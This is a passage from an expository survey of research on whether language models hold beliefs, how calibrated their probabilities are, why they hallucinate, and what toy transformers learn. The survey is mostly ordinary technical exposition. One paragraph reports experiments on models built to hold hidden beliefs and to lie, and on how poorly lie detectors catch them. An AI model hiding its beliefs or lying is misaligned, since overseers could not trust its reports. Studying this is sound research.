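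Token probabilities have a further problem, because they attach to words and a credence attaches to a proposition. Keeling and Street try several rules for getting from one to the other. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model's next-token distribution is this (the numbers are invented, apart from two that Keeling and Street use):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.70 |
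| yes, sure, absolutely | 0.08 |
| No and its equivalents | 0.07 |
| probably | 0.12 |
| anything else | 0.03 |

The simplest rule treats the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.70. Adding the other affirmative tokens gives 0.78. Dividing that by the total for yes and no, so that irrelevant tokens don't count, gives 0.78 / 0.85 = 0.92. This last rule leaves out "probably", which is surely relevant, but there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "probably" with a 70% chance of writing "Yes". All of these figures can change if the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

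This is a strong objection to treating any of these numbers as the model's credence, but the numbers can still be useful. Keeling and Street themselves note that someone who only wants a warning about unreliable answers needs a calibrated signal, whether or not it reflects a credence.

### Which claims evidence could settle

Several of these positions make predictions that experiments could check:

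| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant's token probabilities are best guesses, not odds (Wagner and Abend) | Models with inflated token probabilities write accurate odds when asked | The written odds are no more accurate |
| Any beliefs a model has are about tokens (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Editing states that correlate with a place changes only particular phrases | The edit changes answers about the place in every wording and language |
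| Very good prediction requires understanding (Williamson) | Models that predict the key symbols in new proofs also solve related problems | They predict the symbols and fail the problems |
| A model imitates many speakers (*Role-Play with Large Language Models*) | States that track the apparent speaker control the probabilities | The probabilities stay the same whoever seems to be speaking |
| Models have credences (plausible, for Keeling and Street) | One internal quantity drives answers, hedges and choices | Each of these depends on a separate quantity |

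In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model's internal state is a good candidate for a belief if it is accurate, coherent, uniform (it works the same way across subjects) and in use (it affects what the model does). Most of these criteria come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence weak evidence by itself, because they expect many structures inside a large network to obey the rules of probability approximately without being beliefs.

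Experimenters also need cases in which they already know what a model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs and confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Four lie detectors had worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

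## Mathematical results on calibration and unavoidable errors

Pretraining scores a model on tokens, not answers, so it isn't obvious that a base model's confidence in an answer should indicate whether the answer is right. A team at Apple proved theorems about when a base model's sampled confidence should match how often it is right. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved that a base model whose probabilities match its training text will make up some of the facts it hasn't seen, even if everything in that text is true. Both arguments depend on whether a simple change to the model's probabilities would lower its log loss.

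### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put all wordings of an answer into one class. After "What is the capital of France?", the texts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. Formally, a function B assigns each possible answer z to a question x to one of K classes, and the probability of a class is the total probability of its members:

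π(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with B(x, z) = k

The most probable class is the model's top answer, and its probability v is the model's confidence. Listing every possible wording is impossible, but sampling gives an estimate of v, called sampled confidence. For example, if 35 of 50 answers sampled at temperature 1 mean Paris, v is about 0.7.

The model is confidence-calibrated over the classes if, for every v, its top answer is right on a fraction v of the questions where its confidence is v. The top answer counts as right if it belongs to the same class as the answer in the data. In a trivia set with a good answer key, a right answer is also true, but if the data are web pages that repeat a myth, a model could be perfectly calibrated with the myth as its top answer.

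The definition covers only the top answer. A single random sample is right less often, as with the coin.

### Reweighting the top answer

Suppose a model's top answer is right only 60% of the time on the questions where it has 70% confidence. An obvious repair is to multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by some factor e^τ, then rescale so that everything sums to 1 again. The number τ may depend on the model's confidence v but on nothing else about the question. With τ = −0.442 the factor is 0.643, and the top answer's probability becomes

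0.7 × 0.643 / (0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3) = 0.6

The repair raises the log loss by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the top answer is right and lowers it by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 on the other 40%. The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023, so the model's loss before the repair was higher than it needed to be.

More generally, if the confidence is v and the top answer is right on a share a of the questions, this reweighting changes the average loss by

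ln(1 − v + v e^τ) − aτ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is v − a. If v and a differ, a small τ of the right sign lowers the loss. If they are equal, no τ lowers it, because the curve is bowl-shaped and its lowest point is at τ = 0. So a model is confidence-calibrated exactly when no reweighting of its top answer, as a function of its confidence, lowers the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for every model, every way of grouping answers and every set of questions. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated exactly when such reweighting can lower the loss only slightly.

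The equivalence alone is not evidence that any real model is calibrated, because it also holds for an untrained network and when B groups answers by their number of letters. But it lets us replace a question about accuracy with the question of whether pretraining would have missed such an improvement.

### What remains conjecture

To get from the equivalence to real models, Nakkiran and colleagues need two further claims, for which they have only partial proofs.

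One assumption is that pretraining has already made the improvements that are simple to learn, though the model doesn't have to be the best possible predictor. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports this assumption. It shows that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then the network with the lowest loss among slightly larger ones has almost nothing to gain from them. Real training doesn't find the network with the lowest loss, so the theorem doesn't prove that the assumption holds in practice.

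Some image classifiers are severely overconfident. Their developers often keep training after the log loss on new images has started to rise, because accuracy is still improving. Language-model developers instead watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises. This makes calibration more plausible for language models, but it also means that their calibration depends on this practice.

The gains also have to be absent on each kind of question separately, because a model could be overconfident about geography and underconfident about sport, and the two errors could cancel on average. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model that can recognize geography questions could easily learn a correction just for them. This argument applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions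 built around common misconceptions.

The other claim is that the model can foresee its own answer. A network outputs one token at a time, so it has to carry out any correction to its answers through its token probabilities. For the reweighting above, the new probability of a token is proportional to

old probability × (1 + (e^τ − 1) × g)

where g is the probability that the model will end up giving its top answer if it writes that token next. Here is the first token of an answer about the capital of France, with invented numbers and the same τ of −0.442:

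| First token | Old probability | g | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 1 | 0.343 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0 | 0.133 |
| It | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.524 |

"It" can begin either "It is Paris" or "It is Rome", so its probability barely changes, and the model has to make the rest of the correction when it reaches the name. To compute the last column, the network needs its overall confidence of 0.7 and the values of g before it writes anything. For this it needs only an estimate of how its own answer is likely to turn out, not the capital of France itself.

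Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make the correction if it had these numbers, but not that training would find such a circuit. As a practical test, they suggest training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. If the adapter learns this easily, the model should be calibrated. The test needs no answer key. It also makes the theory easier to refute, because without it, defenders could explain any miscalibrated model by saying that it must have been unable to predict its own answers.

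### Which models should be calibrated?

A base model that answers directly should usually be calibrated, whether it replies in a word or a full sentence, because it can roughly predict its own answer. The argument doesn't depend on model size, so a small model that has learned few facts can still be calibrated if it assigns low confidence to most of its answers.

The argument doesn't apply to models trained by reinforcement learning, because they no longer minimize log loss. If only right answers earn a reward, a model does best by always giving its best guess, so training pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%, even where it is right only 60% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning still uses log loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to harm calibration in the same way. In their later conference abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in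 general, a broader claim than their argument supports.

Step-by-step reasoning should also break calibration, even in a base model. On a hard arithmetic problem, the model can't predict its final answer until it has done the working, which is why the working helps. Suppose 35 of 50 attempts arrive at 72 and the other 15 go wrong in different ways. Across many such problems, the most common answer may be right nearly every time, although the model's confidence in it is only 70%. Giving 72 more probability would lower the loss, but at the start the model can't identify 72 as the answer to favor. The theory predicts only that calibration can fail here, and this example shows how the model could be underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments largely support all three predictions.

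None of this extends to the whole list of answers. If a model gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10%, the theory supports trusting the 60% but doesn't cover the 30%. Calibrating the probability of every answer would require a separate correction for every possible list of probabilities, and that is far too many corrections to learn.

### Writing true sentences is harder than recognizing them

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, relates how often a model hallucinates to how well it could distinguish true statements from false ones. It extends a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which first circulated in 2023.

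The idea is that a model which wrote only valid text would have to give valid text more probability than invalid text. Anyone could then use its probabilities to answer the question "is this output valid?" If that question is hard, writing valid text must be hard too. The precise statement is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

with these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V and E | The valid texts and the errors, which together make up all plausible texts |
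| \|V\| and \|E\| | The number of texts in each set |
| p | The distribution of the training text, which contains no errors |
| p̂ | The model's distribution |
| err | The probability that the model writes an error |
| err_iiv | The share of mistakes on the "is it valid?" test. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from p and half are errors drawn at random from E. The model labels a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/\|E\| |
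| δ | The difference between the total probabilities that p and p̂ give to the texts the model labels valid |

Suppose a made-up language is used only to write about the birthdays of 100 people. Its writers mention each person equally often and always give the right date. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so there are 100 true sentences about dates and 36,400 false ones. V, the set of valid sentences, has 200 members because it also includes sentences such as "I don't know Mia's birthday", one for each person, which the writers never use.

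A model has seen 80 of the 100 birthdays. It mentions everyone equally often, as the writers do, and gives a random date for the 20 people whose birthdays it hasn't seen. About 19.9% of its statements are therefore false (0.2 × 364/365).

The threshold on the validity test is 1/36,400. The model gives each of the 80 sentences it has learned a probability of 1/100, so they all pass. It gives each possible sentence about the other 20 people a probability of 1/36,500, just under the threshold, so it rejects them all, including 20 of the 100 true sentences. These mistakes make up a tenth of the test, so err_iiv = 0.1. The sentences that pass have a total probability of 0.8 both in the language and in the model, so δ = 0. The bound is 2 × 0.1 − 200/36,400 − 0 = 19.5%, just below the actual error rate of 19.9%.

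The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. If the model labels an error as valid, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the model rejects valid texts, those texts make up some share of the training text, which is 20% in the example. When δ = 0, 20% of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts can't fill that 20%, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

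The theorem doesn't imply that every calibrated model makes errors. A model identical to p has δ = 0 and never writes an error, but learning p exactly would take far more data than anyone has.

A weak model can also make errors on things its training data covers thoroughly. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, can't distinguish the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If it continues with "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, its average error rate over the two prompts is ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½, whatever q is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Nature paper, reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the D's in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, spelled the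 word out and found one. A better model can avoid errors like these, but no model can work out a birthday it has no information about.

### Facts that appear only once

Applying the bound to real facts requires an estimate of how many are missing from the training data, since they can't be counted directly. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once approximates the chance that the next example will contain a new fact. This is because if we remove one example at random, its fact is new to the remaining data exactly when it appeared only once in the full data.

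The 100 birthdays show this too. If the training data consists of 161 sentences about people chosen at random, about 20 people never appear and about 32 appear exactly once. Sentences about people who appear once make up 32/161 of the data, or about 20%, which matches the 20 of 100 people who never appear. The model may well have memorized those 32 birthdays. Its errors are about the 20 people missing from the data, and the 32 are useful only for estimating how many people are missing.

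This is the reasoning behind Kalai and colleagues' claim that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full theorem subtracts several terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. With sr = 0.2 and δ = 0, the theorem guarantees these error rates:

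| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

So "at least 20%" is a good approximation for very large datasets only.

The theorem assumes that the answers are arbitrary, meaning that each right answer is picked at random, independently of the others. Since the model's output can't depend on answers it never saw, the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats those answers as if they were drawn after training. Whatever labels the model has given to the possible answers, half of those labels will then be wrong on average. The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that memorizes what it has seen and guesses uniformly about the rest, like the model of the 100 birthdays. Its error rate is at most about sr, so the theorem's lower bound couldn't be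 much higher.

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem covered neither questions nor abstention (declining to answer). It also subtracted 300 times the ratio of true facts to false ones from its bound. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which leaves almost nothing of the bound. The newer theorem subtracts only 2/364, so it gives a useful result for birthdays. The original suits facts with vastly more wrong versions than right ones, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.

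### How far the bounds reach

Few real facts are as arbitrary as the theorem requires. Kalai and Vempala note that some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns such habits can be right about meals it never read about. The bound therefore applies to whatever remains unpredictable after the model has learned all the patterns. Dates of birth remain almost entirely unpredictable, but for many other facts nobody has measured how much does.

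The error rate in the theorem is an average over questions, weighted by how often they come up in the training data, and users may ask a different mix of questions. Almost every national capital appears many times in the data, so the bound for capitals is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Someone who asks only about people who appear in the data in a single obituary could see an error rate far above the average.

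Invented references fit the theory less well. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear in many places, and the theorem's lower bound on their hallucination rate should be low. Yet language models have been notorious for citing articles that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor models, since a network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it means the facts-seen-once theorem doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

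Adding more sentences like "I don't know" to the training text would not necessarily fix the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. It assumes that the training text contains answers to some questions and "I don't know" for others, and that a calibrated model declines each question as often as it is declined in the text. But people write "I don't know" when they lack the answer, not when the model does. The author of an obituary knows the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will supply a date, whether or not the right one appeared in its training text.

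A system that escapes the bound is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The model of the 100 birthdays could also avoid errors by abstaining on the 20 people it never saw, but δ would rise to 0.2, because every sentence it wrote would be above the threshold, compared with only 80% of the training text.

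Log loss penalizes this kind of honesty. If the abstaining model still gave a random date 1% of the time when it mentioned one of the 20 people, its average loss on the training language would be 6.71, compared with 5.79 for the model that always guesses. Pretraining therefore favors the guesser, and a developer who wants the abstainer has to use some other kind of training. (Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks which give no credit for abstaining then push developers back towards guessing.)

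Search also helps, since a system that can look up a birthday isn't limited to what it saw in training. The facts-seen-once theorem doesn't cover facts that such a system can find. Changing how a model generates text would not help, because the proof doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. The theorem applies equally to a text-diffusion model that matches its training text.

The bounds are informative only if δ is small in real base models. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is, using the same kind of reasoning as Nakkiran and colleagues. If someone multiplies the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor s and rescales, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 has size δ. A model with a large δ could therefore lower its loss through this simple adjustment. Having a small δ is a modest requirement, which even a model that gives every text the same probability would meet.

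Direct evidence is harder to get because the threshold depends on |E|, the number of plausible falsehoods, which nobody knows for ordinary language. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4's good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but Kalai and Vempala caution that this differs from the kind of calibration in their theorem. Kalai and colleagues also report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between hallucinations, facts seen once and calibration.

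### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated." They mean the calibration of the distribution a model generates text from, not its judgment of how much it knows. In this sense, δ is small when a model writes high-probability texts as often as they occur in the training text. An assistant that abstains on unfamiliar birthdays is poorly calibrated in this sense, because the people who wrote the training text gave the dates.

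An assistant's stated confidence should still be calibrated, but this is different from not hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered wrongly and reported 0% confidence would have no calibration error, while one that always answered correctly and reported 0% confidence would never hallucinate but would have the largest possible calibration error.

The Apple result is also about the distribution the model generates from, since sampled confidence comes from how often the model writes each answer. An assistant that always writes its best guess can therefore be badly calibrated in this sense and still state accurate odds when asked.

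Together, the two theories suggest that a base model's made-up facts should be fairly easy to spot. If someone's birthday wasn't in the training data, the model's answers should scatter over the calendar. In 50 samples, the most common date will usually appear just twice, giving a sampled confidence of 4%. Kalai and colleagues saw similar scatter in a chat model. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Reward training can remove this warning sign by teaching a model to settle on one guess. A wrong date repeated in all 50 samples has the same sampled confidence as a birthday the model has learned.

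## Experiments on small models trained on data with known probabilities

Nobody can calculate the correct next-token distribution for ordinary English, so researchers can't check a language model's probabilities against it. They therefore also study invented languages. They write a small random process that produces tokens, work out the correct probabilities from its rules, and train a small transformer on the tokens with the usual log loss. Then they compare the network's probabilities and activations with the exact probabilities.

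### Updating a belief

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 50% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. Before the first toss, each coin has a probability of 0.5, and the chance of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the first toss is a head, Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's probability by the chance it gave to that head, then rescales. The belief in the 90% coin becomes

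0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.643

and the chance of another head is

0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757

Further tosses work the same way:

| Tosses so far | Belief in the 90% coin | Chance that the next toss is a head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Head | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| Head, head | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| Head, head, tail | 0.393 | 0.657 |

A transformer trained on many such sequences doesn't need separate information about the coins. Of the sequences that begin with a head, 75.7% have a head in second place, so 0.757 is the forecast with the lowest log loss. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the general result that the predictor with the lowest average log loss averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighting each by that hypothesis's probability given the context. The theorem doesn't establish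 whether a real network learns to make these forecasts, or what it computes to produce them.

The coin in this example never changes. In a hidden Markov model, the process moves between hidden states as it produces tokens. For each token x there is a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j. A belief state η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After the token x, the new belief state is

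η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. It is also the probability that the old belief gave to x. For the two coins, the matrix for heads has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula gives (0.45, 0.25) / 0.70, or (0.643, 0.357), as before.

Two belief states can differ even if they give the same probabilities for the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" can be sure that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random digit. After either pair, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit after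 that is always 0 if the observer saw "01", but only a quarter of the time if the observer saw "10".

### Belief states inside a trained network

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. If we plot the correct belief after every possible context, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The fractal is a demanding test because a network is unlikely to arrange its activations in this pattern by accident.

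For every context, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations at the network's last layer and fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from them. The probe reproduced the fractal. A probe fitted on 20% of the contexts also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which set of probabilities went with which context, the probe put every point near the middle of the triangle, so the pattern didn't come from the fitting procedure. The fractal appeared gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell.

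Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network was tracking more than the next token. The process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give identical probabilities for the next bit. The researchers measured the distance between the network's activations for each pair of belief states. These distances closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

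For this process, no single layer held the whole arrangement, so the probe needed activations from all the layers. The last layer only has to produce the next token's distribution, so it can drop information that matters only for later tokens. Earlier layers can keep that information, because attention makes it available at later positions.

This is a strong objection to describing what a network has learned as "just next-token prediction". Training scores the prediction of every token in a text, so information that doesn't help predict the next token can still lower the loss ten tokens later. Recurrent networks carry a summary of the past forward from token to token, and theory shows that an optimal predictor of this kind must keep everything that bears on the future. Transformers can look back at the earlier tokens, so it is less clear what the theory implies for them, and an experiment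 was needed to find out what they keep.

The theory also doesn't require a network to represent beliefs linearly. Another researcher built a transformer by hand that predicts the two-bits-and-comparison process perfectly without doing so. Failing to find a belief state with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks one.

### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, and each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, processes all those tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 to find out how the network computes beliefs in parallel.

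The attention layer starts with the belief an observer would hold without any context, then adds a separate correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only one the observer had seen. Older tokens count for less because the process's hidden state may have changed since. In one version of the process, the correction is multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention weights and corrections from the theory, and the trained network's values closely matched them.

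The two coins show why adding corrections is only an approximation. One head raises the belief in the 90% coin from 0.5 to 0.643, a correction of 0.143. Adding the same correction for a second head gives 0.786, but the right answer is 0.764. After four heads the sum is 1.071, which can't be a probability, while the right answer is 0.913. The activations just after attention did form a fractal of the wrong shape. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, corrected the shape.

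### Keeping track of several things at once

A text usually depends on many hidden facts, such as its topic, its language and who is speaking. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts, so a network could never hold a separate probability for each combination. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a network would track the facts separately. They ran five small processes side by side and gave each combination of their outputs its own token, 432 in all. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes.

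A single belief about all the combinations of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take only 10. The network needed 11 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in its activations, and it represented the five beliefs in nearly perpendicular directions. Larger networks, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

Separate beliefs about each process are exact only if the tokens don't create correlations between the processes. Shai and colleagues broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. Within a few hundred training steps, the network settled on about 10 dimensions, which kept the beliefs separate, even when this made its predictions worse. With enough noise, it later spread into more dimensions and regained some of the lost accuracy. A network may therefore treat related facts as independent for part of its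 training because that is easier to learn. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the finding to two processes that influence each other, where a linear probe recovered the beliefs about both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

The five-process experiment examines how a network arranges its beliefs. Each belief in these processes corresponds exactly to one next-token prediction, so the experiment is not further evidence that networks represent more than next-token predictions.

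### Does the network use its beliefs?

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, changed a network's activations to test whether it uses the belief states in them. The 2024 experiments had not tested this. In their simplest experiment, each training sequence consists of rolls of one of three biased dice. After a few rolls, the network's middle layers hold a weighted mixture of three patterns, one for each die, with weights close to the correct probabilities that each die is the one being rolled. After many rolls, they hold the pattern for the die being rolled.

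Yan and colleagues then replaced these weights with random ones. The network's predictions moved towards those that the new weights implied, and the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03. KL divergence measures the extra log loss from using one distribution in place of another. A similar change also worked for sequences in which each token depends on the one before, so the beliefs in these networks do control the predictions.

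When training included many rare dice as well as the three common ones, the networks also learned to handle dice they had never encountered, by estimating the frequencies from the rolls. This method used different activations from the ones used to recognize the common dice. Removing the directions for the common dice erased all the benefit of context on those dice but only 12% of it on new ones. Removing the directions for the second method erased 96% of the benefit on new dice and 4% on the common ones. A network can reach the same probability for a six by recognizing a die or by counting its rolls, and you can't tell which from the output alone.

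The mixture picture also has limits. Yan and colleagues trained another network on sequences with a hidden string of balanced brackets, such as "(()())", scattered among random tokens. The next bracket can depend on one from much earlier, so no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to predict it. This network's activations reflected the entire sequence of brackets so far, rather than settling into a small set of patterns. The number of brackets still open accounted for less than half of the variation in the activations.

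### How accurate can the updates be?

Agarwal and colleagues call their test tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels", after the tunnels in which engineers test model aircraft. Each task has a known right answer and too many possibilities for a network to memorize. In one, the network has to learn a code that pairs each of 20 symbols with another. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, and every sequence uses a new one. After the network has seen 12 pairs, eight possible outputs remain for the next symbol, so each should get a probability of 1/8.

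They measured accuracy in bits of uncertainty. Eight equally likely options amount to 3 bits, and two amount to 1 bit. The error is the average difference between the uncertainty in the network's distribution and the uncertainty in the correct one. The second task was to follow a hidden Markov model with five states, again with new rules for every sequence. The third was to memorize pairs of symbols and then supply the partner of one of them. Four kinds of network took part:

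| Network | Secret code: error in bits | Hidden Markov model: error in bits | Recall of pairs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba, which updates a compressed state and learns what to keep | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP, a plain network without attention or memory | 1.85 | 0.40 | Not reported |

Two distributions can have the same uncertainty and still favor different tokens. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the transformers' full distributions with the correct ones and found them very close.

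The large gaps in the table are more informative than the small ones. A transformer of nearly the same size, with settings tuned for the hidden Markov task, reached an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the error of the transformer in the table. This makes Mamba's lead over the transformer on this task hard to interpret.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the results by the abilities to add up evidence, carry a belief forward while the hidden state changes, and find a stored item by its content. They credit transformers with all three, Mamba with the first two and LSTMs with only the first. This seems to underrate Mamba, which got nearly every pair right but took longer to learn. It may also underrate LSTMs. In the 2026 experiments with five processes, Shai and colleagues could read all five beliefs from an LSTM's activations, although the rules there were the same for every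 sequence.

High accuracy at one sequence length doesn't guarantee high accuracy at another. The tuned transformer was trained on sequences of 20 observations, and its error grew to a still small 0.029 bits at 50. A version without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 but 1.79 bits at 50. Anyone who tested it only at the training length would have concluded that it had learned Bayes' rule.

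### From invented processes to human text

These networks had an easier task than language models do. Their data came from processes with few hidden states, and they could train on as much of it as they needed. The 2024 experiments used three to five states and two or three tokens, while a language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that the states behind human text must outnumber the dimensions of any network's activations, so a language model can keep only a compressed version of the ideal belief. Experiments on such small processes can't establish what information is lost in that compression.

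More realistic toy languages partly solve this problem. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) uses invented grammars that generate each sentence from a hidden tree of nested parts, as when a clause contains phrases and a phrase contains words. Parley can still calculate the best possible loss. A transformer trained to predict the last token of each sentence learned in stages, first using only the preceding few tokens and then inferring more and more of the tree. Probes found the most abstract parts of the tree in the middle layers.

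The match with the ideal belief weakens as the text becomes more natural. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on natural-looking text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear probe recovered the correct belief only roughly (R² = 0.49). It identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

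Larger models can also form belief states about a process that appears only in their prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B did so when its prompt contained sequences from hidden Markov models. However, its output probabilities were closer to those of a simpler predictor. Its activations contained information about what would come next that its output didn't fully reflect, so a model's token probabilities can understate what it represents internally.

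Experiments on toy data can therefore prove that next-token training can produce belief states and nearly exact updates. But researchers have to study large models themselves to learn which hidden facts a model of English tracks, or how accurate its probabilities are.

### The reversal curse

In all the experiments so far, the network draws conclusions from text in its input. Facts stored in a model's weights are less flexible. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. They then tested whether the models could give the description from the name, and the name from the description.

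| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model. The first row is lower partly because an exact match is harder for a description than for a name. Training on other facts in both orders did not help, and neither did using larger models. When the same sentence was in the prompt instead of the training data, models could reverse it easily.

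The token probabilities showed no sign that the models had learned the reversed fact. In one run of the largest model, the log probability after a description averaged −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one. Statistical tests across all the runs found no difference between the two. The right name was therefore not ranked just below the top answer, where another prompt or a higher temperature might have produced it.

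The effect was weaker for real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name from each pair, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. Most text about the two presumably mentions him first. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data.

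"A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, so their token probabilities can differ even though they state the same fact. But the model's output was poor even as a prediction of text. Writers often state the same fact in both orders, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to one version after being given the other.

### What causes it?

Log loss on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" rewards the model for predicting the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training therefore stores information about the film with the name, but not the other way round.

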